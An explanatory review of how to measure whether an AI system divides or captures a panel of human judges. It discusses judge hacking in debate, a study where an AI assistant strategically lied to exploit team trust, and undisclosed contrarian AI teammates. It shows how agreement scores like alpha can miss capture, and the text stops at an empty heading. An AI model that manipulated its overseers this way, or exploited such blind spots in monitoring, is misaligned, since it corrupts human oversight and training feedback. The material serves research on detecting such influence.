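# Measuring whether an AI system has divided or captured a panel of human judges

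## What it means to divide or capture a panel, and what can be counted

AI developers rely on human judges to compare a model's answers, mark its mistakes and decide whether its work is fit to use, and they feed many of those verdicts back into training. When several judges assess the same item and a stated rule combines their verdicts into one decision, they form a panel. An AI system that can sway the judges may divide or capture the panel. It divides the panel if it leaves the judges more split than they would otherwise have been, perhaps too split to decide. It captures the panel if it brings the panel to the answer it favours when the panel would otherwise have chosen differently. Both are hard to measure because people also disagree and change their minds for good reasons.

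The usual argument for having several judges is that people who err independently tend to err in different directions, so pooling their answers cancels some of the errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, apply this idea to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. They study debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. A single judge has biases, and an AI that gains from winning may learn to exploit them, which researchers call judge hacking. A varied panel should be harder to exploit, since a trick that works on one member may fail on another. This argument is mostly theoretical so far. Carro and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments used one judge per debate.

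### Swaying a person and swaying a panel

Much of the research on AI persuasion measures one person at a time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. The AI shifted ratings by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen lay persuaders did.

That figure is an average, but a panel's decision depends on which judges cross the line between one verdict and the other. Suppose five judges rate a claim from 0 to 100, vote yes if their rating is above 50, and start at 80, 75, 70, 60 and 20. The vote is 4 to 1 for yes. Lowering every rating by eight points leaves the vote at 4 to 1. The average shift is also eight points if the 70 and the 60 both drop to 45 and the other ratings stay the same, but then the panel votes no by 3 to 2.

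An AI that addresses a panel does not need to convince every judge. Under majority rule, it needs three votes on a panel of five, and it may already have some of them before it says anything. Under a unanimity rule, one judge who holds out can block a decision.

### A difference from something nobody sees

Division and capture are both differences between what a panel did and what it would have done without the AI's influence. D is the panel's decision on an item under that influence, and D₀ is the decision it would have reached without it. Suppose the AI favours answer *a*, because it argues for *a* or because its instructions or training reward *a*. The AI has captured the panel if D is *a* and D₀ is not. Division can be defined using any number that rises with disagreement, such as the share of pairs of judges who give different verdicts. If this number is s with the influence and s₀ without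 it, the AI has divided the panel when s is larger than s₀. At the extreme, the panel reaches no decision where it would have reached one.

Nobody can observe D₀ or s₀ for a panel that has already met the AI, because judges cannot unread an argument. Researchers have to estimate these values from control panels, comparable panels that judge the same items without the influence under test. Random assignment is the best guarantee that the panels are comparable.

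The estimate applies to a set of panels and does not identify which ones the AI captured. If 60 of 100 panels that met the AI choose *a*, against 35 of 100 control panels, the AI has raised the share by 25 points. The number of captured panels could well be higher than 25, because the AI's arguments may also have dissuaded some panels that would otherwise have chosen *a*, and those losses offset some of the captures.

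A less demanding comparison uses each panel as its own control. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) did this with groups of three people who allocated a donation budget among charities. In the larger of its two studies, every group went through three rounds in random order, two with an AI facilitator and one without. This removes differences between groups, but each group judges different charities in each round, so the comparison works only on average over many groups.

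### Three ballots and a rule

The most informative design collects three verdicts from each judge, because the final decision alone gives little idea of how the panel reached it. Each judge casts the first, the independent ballot, in private before meeting the AI or the other judges. The judge votes again in private after the AI has made its case, and a third time after the panel has talked. Changes between the first and second ballots reflect the AI's effect on individual judges. Changes between the second and third reflect the judges' effect on one another, through which the AI can also influence judges it failed to convince directly.

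Carro and colleagues collected all three ballots from people, with a confidence rating from 0 to 100 each time. Their human panels talked for three to ten minutes under a neutral coordinator. If the AI takes part in the discussion, there can be no middle ballot. Parisi and colleagues collected private allocations before and after a five-minute chat that included the facilitator, so they needed the rounds without a facilitator to separate its influence from the members' influence on each other. Either way, control panels should cast the same ballots as the other panels, because writing down a first answer may itself make people cling to it.

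The decision rule then turns verdicts into a decision. Majority rule requires more than half of the judges to agree, a supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as four of five, and unanimity requires all of them. In confidence-weighted voting, each verdict counts in proportion to how sure the judge claims to be, so four judges who are 20 per cent confident lose to one who is 90 per cent confident. This gives an AI another way to capture the panel, because it could change the result by raising or lowering judges' confidence without changing any verdicts. Carro and colleagues compared plain and confidence-weighted voting with free discussion, and with AI judges they also tried discussion that had to end in consensus.

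Whether an AI gains from dividing a panel also depends on what happens when the panel fails to decide. If a hung panel means the AI's work goes ahead, an AI aiming for that outcome gains as much from dividing the judges as from convincing them. If a hung panel means rejection, division can only help an AI aiming to block the item.

### Four candidate measures

If an AI system has divided a panel, its judges should agree less than judges on control panels do. Researchers usually express agreement as a single score, often Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

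**Accuracy lost** is how much less often the panel is right after the AI's influence than it would have been from the independent ballots alone. Measuring it requires items with a known right answer, and many items that panels judge have no agreed answer. For those items, and for cases where the AI happens to argue for the truth, a better measure is directional pull, which is how far verdicts move toward the AI's side whether or not that side is right.

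The **minority-capture rate** is the share of panels whose outcome follows the AI even though it won over fewer than half of the judges. Computing it requires each judge's vote before and after, because totals don't show when judges switch sides in opposite directions. A related figure, the share of outnumbered judges who give up their verdict during discussion, measures how readily a panel moves toward its larger side.

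The **deadlock rate** is the share of panels that reach no decision within the time or number of rounds allowed. It means little without a control, because panels can deadlock for other reasons. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), where AI models played every member of a film's jury, the most common outcome was a hung jury.

### Computing alpha

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as

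α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the judges and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if verdicts had nothing to do with the items. Here are five judges and three items.

| Judge | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | yes | no |
| E | no | yes | no |

Five judges make ten pairs on each item, or thirty across the three items. On item 1, judge E disagrees with each of the other four, which gives four disagreeing pairs. Items 2 and 3 have none. Observed disagreement is therefore 4/30, or 0.133.

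Expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the fifteen will differ. With nine yes and six no, 9 × 6 = 54 of the 105 possible pairs mix a yes with a no, so Dₑ is 54/105, or 0.514. Alpha is 1 − 0.133/0.514, or 0.741.

The correction for chance can be large. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two judges agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095 because fourteen of their twenty verdicts are "no", and random verdicts in that proportion would match almost as often. Alpha also requires several items. With a single split item, the pairs of verdicts within that item are the only pairs there are, so observed and expected disagreement are equal and alpha is zero, whether the split is 4 to 1 or 3 to 2.

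### Five judges, three outcomes

Suppose the right answer to item 1 in the table is yes. Alone, the judges vote 4 to 1 for it. Suppose also that control panels show this vote would not have changed. An AI that argues for no might win over one judge, making the vote 3 to 2, or win over three, making it 1 to 4. The votes on items 2 and 3 stay the same.

| | Alone, 4 to 1 | After division, 3 to 2 | After capture, 1 to 4 |
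|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha over the three items (same under any rule) | 0.741 | 0.625 | 0.741 |
| Judges who are right on item 1 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Decision by majority | right | right | wrong |
| Decision under unanimity | none | none | none |
| Judges won over by the AI | – | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Minority capture, either rule | – | no | no |
| Deadlock by majority | no | no | no |
| Deadlock under unanimity | yes | yes | yes |

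Alpha changes when the panel is divided but not when it is captured, because after capture four judges still agree and one still disagrees, even though the four are now wrong. Alpha stays exactly the same partly because of which other two items were chosen. If a fourth item is added on which one judge votes yes and four vote no, capture lowers alpha from 0.62 to 0.58. That is still a small drop for a panel that has reversed its decision, and experiments with real groups have run into the same problem.

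Under majority rule, measuring accuracy detects the capture. It misses the division if applied only to the panel's decision, which is correct both before and after. In the individual verdicts, however, the share of correct judges falls from 80 to 60 per cent and the margin shrinks to one vote.

Neither column shows minority capture. In the first case, the AI won over one judge but lost the decision. In the second, it got the majority decision it wanted, but only by converting three of the five judges. If the panel had started at 3 to 2 against the AI, converting one judge would have been enough.

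Under a unanimity rule, the three situations look identical, since no panel in the table has five matching votes. Telling them apart would require letting the judges talk and then counting again. A panel at 4 to 1 might persuade the last judge and finish with the right answer, while a panel at 1 to 4 might do the same and finish with the wrong one. A rule requiring four votes of five would separate the three cases without further discussion, giving a right decision, a deadlock and a wrong decision. The same influence on the same people can therefore be recorded as no effect, a hung panel or an error, depending on a rule set before the AI said anything.

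### Honest splits and good arguments

Even a perfect count does not show whether the AI did anything wrong. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three people choose the best of three job candidates. Each member received private information that pointed to a different candidate, so the members had good reason to disagree before any AI was involved. Some of the groups then had an AI facilitator that summed up the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate. All three members picked the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of those groups, against 32.6 per cent of the groups without one. The facilitated groups were also more likely to vote unanimously. Someone who did not know the right answer would see more agreement and changed decisions, which is roughly what a successful capture would look like. We can tell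 that the AI helped because it had no information about which candidate was best and no instruction to promote one, and because the groups' choices improved. In ordinary oversight people often know neither of these things, so they need separate tests for honest disagreement.

### What experiments exist

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had an AI try to divide or capture a panel of people and then measured agreement, accuracy, how many judges were won over, and deadlock together. The evidence comes from studies that each reproduced part of this setup.

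The closest study is *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), in which 25 teams of three university students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round the students answered alone, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, and then each divided points among the four players, including the AI, by how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points given to players with the right answer. For the first ten rounds the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time and did no deliberate harm. For the remaining fifteen, a program chose when the assistant should give a wrong answer, using a model of how the students' trust rises and falls. When the assistant lied, it gave the same answer as the team's most accurate player so far, provided that player was wrong in that round.

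Average scores fell under both versions of this attacker. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams whose attacker had learned its model of trust from data (p < 0.01), but not for the 12 whose attacker used a simpler psychological model (p = 0.12). Musaffar and colleagues compared each team with its own first ten rounds and had no control teams that played all 25 with an honest assistant, so tiredness or a run of harder questions could explain some of the drop. The students also placed their points separately and never had to agree, so there was no joint verdict for the AI to capture and the team could not deadlock.

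In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) later used the same games to test whether language models could spot the attack. They gave the models the chat logs, answers and points, but not the trivia questions. The best models told helpful stretches of play from adversarial ones about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Every model without extra training classed the assistant as helpful when it saw only a single round.

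The closest human evidence on division comes from *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 905 people into groups of three, some of which included one or two undisclosed AI teammates instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. Contrarian teammates lowered the quality of discussion and people's sense that they could speak up safely, and participants were poor at telling which teammates were AI. This shows that an AI can harm how a group works together without the members knowing the source. The study did not measure whether a panel divided, because participants finished the task individually and the researchers took no group verdict.

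Group votes decide the outcome in *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), which reports on 21 games of Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority tries to avoid being voted out. One player in each game was an AI. The others knew this but did not know which player it was, and the AI won about as often as people did, both as a deceiver and as an ordinary player. The paper reports who won, but the researchers also released a record of every vote, so someone could still work out how the AI's messages split the voters or swayed them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game with one deceiver against five villagers, but all the players are AI models. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reverses the setup needed here, with three AI agents pressing a single person.

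Other experiments placed AI systems with no hostile aim in human groups. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found that the share of AI agents in a group affected whether the group converged and whose wording it converged on. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes two live studies with 894 people, in which an AI facilitator was told to stay neutral on contested motions. Participants' views moved toward the motions by only 0.15 on a five-point scale, but the authors warn that people could misuse such facilitators to steer group decisions.

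Carro and colleagues used human judges, ballots at all three stages and several decision rules, which is most of what a direct test would need. But their human panels read debates with an AI arguing for each side. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer, whether true or false, it faced one human judge at a time.

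## Groups that shared out money or agreed on words: agreement scores that missed the AI's influence

In the worked example of five judges, alpha was the same before and after the AI captured the panel. Two experiments with real groups suggest that this result isn't limited to that small example. In the charity study by Parisi and colleagues, people agreed about equally well whether or not an AI led the discussion, but the share of money that went to one charity differed. Chen and colleagues had people and AI agents settle on a common description of a shape. Two of their groups agreed to a similar degree, but one settled on a description typical of people and the other on one typical of AI agents.

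### The charity study

The 879 people in the charity study decided how nine charities would share $7,200 of real money. Each group of three considered three of the charities per round, and its allocation was the average of the answers its members gave privately after the chat.

The smaller of the two studies, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The larger, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash but gave it two different sets of instructions. With one set, it summed up people's views without suggesting figures. With the other, it stepped in when it noticed a common problem, such as a member going quiet or everyone agreeing before anyone had given a reason. Neither set included an instruction to favour any charity.

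The main outcome was the change in Krippendorff's alpha from the members' private allocations before the chat to those after it. Each charity counts as an item and each member's share for it as a verdict. Since the shares are numbers, alpha uses the squared difference between them, so a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10. Parisi and colleagues converted alpha to a score from 0 to 100 with the formula (300α + 100)/4, which turns an alpha of 1 into 100 and an alpha of 0 into 25.

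| Facilitator in the larger study | Mean score before chat | Mean score after chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 |
| Summing up | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 |
| Watching for problems | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 |

Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference. The paper describes the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, but groups gained less with the problem-watching facilitator than with none. Each average change has a standard error of about two points, so a small effect in either direction is still possible.

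The facilitators changed how groups divided the money, though someone looking only at alpha would have concluded that they had no effect. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the problem-watching facilitator than in rounds without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the one that summed up (p < 0.001). An equal share among the three charities in a round is 33 points, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share.

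At the end, participants tended to say they preferred having an AI facilitator, but the ratings they gave right after each round hardly differed. Satisfaction averaged 4.5 out of 5 with or without it, and feeling heard averaged 4.4 with it and 4.5 without it. Many participants said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but turns were divided among members about as unevenly with it as without it. Asking judges whether they liked an AI's involvement is therefore a poor way to find out whether it steered them.

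### How a neutral facilitator could move money

Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators steered groups by repeating members' proposals, which can make an unusual proposal seem more official than it is. One transcript shows how this might happen. A group was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had given the orphans 20 per cent, and another had given them nothing but was happy to change. The facilitator repeated the second member's split, and the first member offered to go along with it. The facilitator then put 50/50/0 to the group three times, until everyone had accepted. The group may well have chosen that split anyway, since all three members preferred the animal charities from the start.

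In another chat, the facilitator, GPT-5 mini, offered three splits before anyone had expressed a view, and one member picked one of them. The facilitator later averaged that member's split with another member's and asked the group to accept the result. The first member typed "accept", and the facilitator used the average as that member's preference when it next calculated a compromise. Time ran out before the group agreed.

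Summaries can also work against unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 paper on AI summaries of public opinion, tested how well models represented individual opinions when summarising 1,000 at a time. People who considered their view a minority one were represented less well than everyone else. It is therefore hard to predict which way an AI facilitator's summaries will push a group, so researchers have to check the group's actual decisions.

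### How strong the evidence of steering is

The charity task left little room for an AI to increase agreement, because the median score after the chat was already 100 without a facilitator. Everyone had the same information, and groups that agreed more had more say over the final donations. Agreement could still have fallen, but the facilitators, who were not trying to divide the groups, did not significantly reduce it.

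The evidence of steering is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and sized the study to detect changes in agreement rather than steering. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, and if these were independent, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of at least one falling below p = 0.05 by luck. The paper reports no correction for this, but the result for the Global Fund for Women would remain significant after a simple one, because its p-value of 0.001 multiplied by 18 is less than 0.02.

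A correction of that kind would leave other problems. Three people who have just agreed on a split give almost the same figures, so a test that treats them as three separate observations exaggerates the evidence. Each charity also came up in only one of a group's three rounds, which leaves roughly 75 groups per condition for any one charity. The two drops for the Global Fund for Women are not fully independent, because both are measured against the same rounds without a facilitator. If the groups in those rounds happened to be unusually generous to the fund, both facilitators would appear to have steered money away from it.

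The published comparison uses only the final allocations, so it does not show whether the groups already differed before the AI said anything. Subtracting each person's private first allocation from their final one would remove much of any earlier difference. The smaller study also found that one model's groups gave more to an animal charity, but it had no rounds without a facilitator, so its baseline had to come from elsewhere.

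All this makes the steering plausible but far from settled. The problem with alpha follows from the arithmetic, whether or not the steering happened.

### The same alpha with the money reversed

Suppose three people divide a budget among charities A, B and C, and an AI then persuades each of them to swap the shares of A and B.

| | A, B, C before the swap | A, B, C after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 50, 30, 20 | 30, 50, 20 |
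| Member 2 | 60, 20, 20 | 20, 60, 20 |
| Member 3 | 50, 20, 30 | 20, 50, 30 |
| Group's allocation | 53.3, 23.3, 23.3 | 23.3, 53.3, 23.3 |
| Alpha | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Score in the charity study | 90 | 90 |

Thirty per cent of the budget has moved from A to B, but alpha has not changed. Alpha depends on how far apart the members are on each charity and how spread out all nine numbers are, and swapping two columns changes neither. With yes-or-no verdicts, reversing every judge's verdict on every item also leaves alpha the same.

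Parisi and colleagues also tried other measures, including the distance between members' allocations and how far each member moved toward the group's average. These would miss the swap too, since they also measure how close people are to one another. Measuring how far each person moved from their own first answer would show that answers had changed, but not which charity had gained.

Alpha can also change when the members get no closer together or further apart. Suppose they start with the numbers in the left-hand column, and the AI persuades all three to move 5.5 points from A to B. The gaps between members on each charity stay the same, but the score drops from 90 to 83. If they move 5.5 points from B to A instead, it rises to 94. Moving money toward A, the favourite, spreads out the nine numbers, so the same gaps are smaller relative to the overall spread.

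The agreement score can be misleading when people split the money almost equally. If three people choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34, they agree about almost everything, yet alpha is −1/3 and the score is 0, the same as if each had given the whole budget to a different charity. One of the ready-made splits that GPT-5 mini offered was 33/33/34. If all three members had liked the idea of an even split but put the spare point in different places, the facilitator would have appeared to divide them completely.

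### A panel that approves almost everything

A related problem is that alpha can be low when an AI has persuaded nearly everyone on a panel to give the same yes-or-no verdict. Suppose three judges assess ten items and give 29 approvals and one rejection. Of the 30 pairs of verdicts on the same item, 28 match, so raw agreement is 93 per cent. Observed disagreement is 2/30, or 1/15. Expected disagreement is also 1/15, because 29 of the 435 possible pairs of verdicts are mixed. Alpha is therefore 0, the score for agreement no better than chance.

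A control panel might unanimously approve five of the items, unanimously reject four, and split on the tenth, with two judges rejecting it and one approving. Raw agreement is again 93 per cent, but alpha is 0.87. If the AI had brought about the first panel's approvals, a researcher comparing the two alphas would see a sharp drop and might conclude that the AI had divided the judges, when in fact it had captured them. If the first panel's last dissenting judge also approves, alpha becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

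This also happens in practice. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five judges sorted several collections of requests to coding models. In one collection, the majority chose the same label for 1,993 of 1,995 requests, yet kappa, a close relative of alpha, was near zero. It was also near zero for three similar collections. *Exposía* (2026), a paper on assessing academic writing, notes that a few scattered departures from the usual rating can push alpha below zero. In the example above, a second rejection on a different item would lower alpha to about −0.04, even though 87 per cent of pairs would still match.

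Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) argues that it is, and reports that six chance-corrected scores, including alpha and kappa, predicted true reliability less well than plain percentage agreement did. It adds that Krippendorff acknowledged in a published exchange that alpha does not measure agreement between coders. In defence of the scores, Kraemer and colleagues hold that reliability is meant to be hard to show when the items are nearly all alike, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023). Krippendorff similarly explains that alpha is zero if observers cannot tell the items apart.

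The defenders have a point about panels that check an AI's work. A panel that approves 29 times out of 30 provides almost no information about which items are better, and an alpha of 0 reflects that. The score is misleading only when someone takes it to mean that the judges disagree. Reporting raw agreement next to alpha prevents this mistake, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does so for its AI judges. The share of verdicts on each side should be reported too. If raw agreement stays high while alpha falls and approvals climb toward 100 per cent, the panel may have stopped telling good work from bad. But the items may all be good, so this comparison also needs a control panel.

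### Agreement that comes from the AI

An AI can also raise agreement by giving every judge the same suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 people to label quotes from community conversations, with five people per quote. Only some of them saw AI-suggested labels. The annotators worked separately, so the AI could affect their agreement only through the suggestions they shared.

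All five annotators gave the same label as GPT-4 for 8 per cent of the labels it proposed when they couldn't see its suggestions, and for 38 per cent when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. The share matched by at least three of the five rose from 40 per cent to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the interface presented the suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Basing vaccine decisions on data came up in 4 of the 200 quotes in the unassisted labels, and in 19 with text suggestions from the AI.

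Schroeder and colleagues warn that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises agreement between them. The extra agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. The labels were a matter of interpretation, so the AI may sometimes have noticed things that people missed, but the higher agreement did not prove that the annotators had checked carefully.

But agreement can also rise without capture. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) had people label ambiguous videos, either from scratch or starting with labels filled in by an AI. Their agreement score was 0.67 with the AI's labels and 0.62 without, where 1 is a perfect match. The people who had help were no further from the consensus of those who worked unaided, and the paper concludes that they checked and corrected the AI's suggestions. Agreement rose in both experiments, and we can tell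 them apart only by comparing the results with those of unassisted people. In the hiring task of Córdova and colleagues, facilitators likewise made unanimity more common, but they also made correct choices more common.

### Agreeing on how to describe a shape

The description game has no verdicts or right answer, but it is useful here because Chen and colleagues measured both how much a group agreed and whose contribution it agreed on. Each group had 24 members, some human and some AI, who all looked at the same abstract figure made from geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, they worked in new random pairs. Both partners wrote a sentence describing the figure, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The people earned more money for higher scores. They knew a partner might be an AI, but not how many AI members there were, if any.

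Chen and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the average similarity between all members' sentences in the final round. They used a language model to turn every sentence into a list of numbers, then calculated similarity by comparing these lists.

| Share of AI members | People | AI members | Final agreement | Difference from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
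| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4% |

By this measure, the groups with 3 and 18 AI members look much alike, but their descriptions had little in common. The group with 3 AI members settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 settled on words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". An AI model rated from 0 to 1 how far the descriptions compared the figure to something in the real world, and the average was 0.80 with 3 AI members and 0.05 with 18.

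The recovery at 75 per cent may also be weaker evidence about people than it appears. The average covers every pair of members, and in that group 153 of the 276 pairs were two AI members and only 15 were two people. The AI members' sentences were already more alike than the people's before the game began, so a good part of the final agreement could be between AI members. A study of human judges should leave the AI's own answers out of the agreement score.

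Judging by the participant numbers, each condition also appears to have had only one session of 24 members. Members of a session copy one another, so one phrase that became popular early could raise or lower the whole group's result. The large drop with 8 AI members is harder to explain by chance than the 8 per cent rise with 3, but repeated sessions would make both results more convincing.

Less similar wording isn't always a sign of division, either. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found that the average similarity between people's posts was 0.40 in discussions without AI and about 0.30 in discussions with it, and interpreted this as people covering a broader range of ideas. Judges could likewise give more varied reasons and still reach the same verdict.

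### Whose words and whose ideas prevailed

To see who had adapted to whom, Chen and colleagues recorded the average position of the people's sentences and of the AI members' sentences in the first round. They then measured how much closer each member had moved to the other side's starting point by the end. In groups where at least a third of the members were AI, people moved toward the AI members more than the AI members moved toward them. With three AI members, the AI members seemed to move more than the people did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

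The researchers also measured whether people or AI members had used the group's lasting words early on. They kept the words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds and counted how often each side had used each word in the three rounds starting with its first appearance. They divided these counts by each side's share of the group so that a larger side would not get more credit for its size. A word scores 0 if only people used it in those early rounds, 1 if only AI members did, and 0.5 if both sides used it equally often relative to their size. The average across words gives more weight to those that were more common at the end.

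When a third of the members were AI, the average score was 0.607. The paper describes this as the AI members contributing 60.7 per cent of the final words, which overstates their influence. For a single word, a score of 0.607 would mean that the AI members made about 44 per cent of the early uses, which is still more than their third of the group.

To score ideas, Chen and colleagues used software to break each sentence down into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and then to group sentences with similar content. They calculated the same kind of score for each group that lasted to the end. When 75 per cent of the members were AI, the score reached 1, meaning that every lasting idea had come from the AI members.

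The score for ideas divided by the score for words is above 1 when the AI members shaped the ideas more than the vocabulary. This ratio was 0.60 when a third of the members were AI, 1.24 when half were, and 1.27 when 75 per cent were. The ratio of 0.60 implies a score of about 0.36 for ideas, below the even point of 0.5, so people still supplied more of the ideas in those groups, even though the AI members supplied more than their share of the words.

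In a questionnaire afterwards, people agreed less with their group's final description when the group had more AI members. This evidence is thin, since only six people took part in the 75 per cent group. Still, the finding is a reason to let judges answer in private after a discussion, because people may repeat a group's wording without accepting it.

### AI members that would not budge

Chen and colleagues repeated the game with 8 AI members and 16 people, but this time they told the AI members to keep their own wording unless a partner's matched how they saw the figure. Agreement fell by a further 9.6 per cent, from 0.534 to about 0.48, while the ratio of ideas to words rose from 0.599 to 1.304. The researchers conclude that stubbornness made it harder for the group to agree but gave the AI members more influence over its ideas.

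The same AI behaviour could both divide a panel of judges and steer them. A researcher who measured only agreement would see the division and could easily assume that the AI had failed to influence them.

The ratio alone does not prove that the AI members gained influence over ideas, because it also rises if their influence over words falls. If the score for words stayed at 0.607, the new ratio means the score for ideas rose from 0.36 to about 0.79. If the score for ideas stayed at 0.36, the score for words must have fallen to about 0.27. Reporting the two scores separately shows which of these happened.

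Other versions of the game suggest that an AI's influence depends on its behavior as well as on the number of AI members. When the AI members were told to imitate their partners, agreement did not change significantly and the ratio fell to 0.342. When a smaller, less capable model replaced them, agreement rose to 0.725 and the ratio fell to 0.462. Chen and colleagues think the weaker model could not describe the figure consistently enough from round to round to move people toward its descriptions.

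### Comparing the outcome with what the AI wanted

There is a simpler way to measure whose preference prevailed on panels that allocate money or give ratings. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents stood in for people with different priorities and negotiated a shared budget. The researchers measured each agent's influence as the overlap between the budget its persona wanted beforehand and the budget the group adopted. The overlap ranges from 0 points, for no spending in common, to 100, for identical budgets. Agents gained influence by speaking later, sending longer messages and being less cooperative. No humans took part in the negotiation, so human judges might react differently to the same tactics.

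The charity example shows what this would add to alpha. Suppose the AI's target split was 20/60/20. One way to calculate its overlap with the group's allocation is to add up the smaller of the two shares for each charity. The overlap rises from 63 points before the swap to 93 afterwards, while alpha stays the same. Control panels are still necessary, because a group may have favoured the AI's split all along.

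Judges' written reasons need a different approach. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote essays about social media with an AI assistant that was either positive or critical about it. The researchers compared the topics in the AI's suggestions with those in the finished essays, and with the topics people chose when writing without help. People with the positive assistant wrote more about benefits such as staying in touch with friends, and people with the critical one wrote more about harms such as bullying. The study looked at individual writers, but the same comparison could show whether an AI's arguments appear in judges' explanations of their verdicts.

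All these measures require knowing what the AI favours. The charity facilitators had no stated preference, so Parisi and colleagues had to look for shifts across all nine charities and risk finding some by chance. A follow-up could ask the facilitating model to divide the money itself before each chat, then test whether groups move toward its allocation. That would replace 18 separate comparisons with a single prediction for each facilitator.

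## Judges who stop being independent: estimation groups and panels of AI judges

Agreement and influence scores do not show whether a panel's answers became less accurate. Panels can lose accuracy when members stop judging independently, even when no AI is involved. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which people guess a number, see others' guesses and guess again.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. For two questions, students did not see the others' answers. For another two, they saw the group's average before each new estimate, and for the other two they saw everyone's earlier estimates. They sat in separate cubicles, could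 not talk, and were paid only for accuracy, so conforming itself earned them nothing.

When students could see other answers, their estimates drew much closer together and their confidence rose, but the group's error barely changed. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. With the 12 estimates sorted, a range extending outward from the middle had to include about one more estimate on each side before it contained the correct answer.

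The researchers measured these effects on logarithms of the estimates, because a few people guessed far too high. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the ordinary average of the first guesses was 2,644. The geometric mean, which very large guesses affect much less, was 132. The difference between the two means also explains a small improvement in the groups that saw averages. The average they saw was usually too high and the group's geometric mean was usually too low, so people who moved toward the average happened to move the geometric mean closer to the truth.

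### What the spread of answers does for a group

A simple identity connects a group's error to the spread of its answers. Let T be the true value, xᵢ the estimate of judge i, and x̄ the average estimate. Each judge's error has two parts:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − T)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the judges also produces a term that multiplies the two parts together. That term vanishes, because the judges' distances from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

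(x̄ − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

The group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their answers. In this example, five judges estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. In the second column, each judge has moved halfway toward the group's average, and in the third, halfway toward an AI's suggestion of 140.

| | Alone | Halfway to the group's average | Halfway to the AI's 140 |
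|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 70, 90, 110, 120, 160 | 90, 100, 110, 115, 135 | 105, 115, 125, 130, 150 |
| Group's average | 110 | 110 | 125 |
| Average squared error of members | 1,020 | 330 | 855 |
| Spread | 920 | 230 | 230 |
| Group's squared error | 100 | 100 | 625 |

The second column resembles what happened in Zurich. Individual estimates improve a great deal, but the group's estimate does not improve, because the spread of the estimates falls by exactly as much as the average individual error.

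With the AI, the members are still more accurate on average than they were alone, but the group's squared error is more than six times as large. A researcher who tracked only individual accuracy would conclude that the AI had helped. Tracking the spread wouldn't expose the problem either, because it falls to 230 in both cases. The researcher would have to measure the error of the group's combined answer to detect the loss of accuracy.

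### When seeing other answers helps

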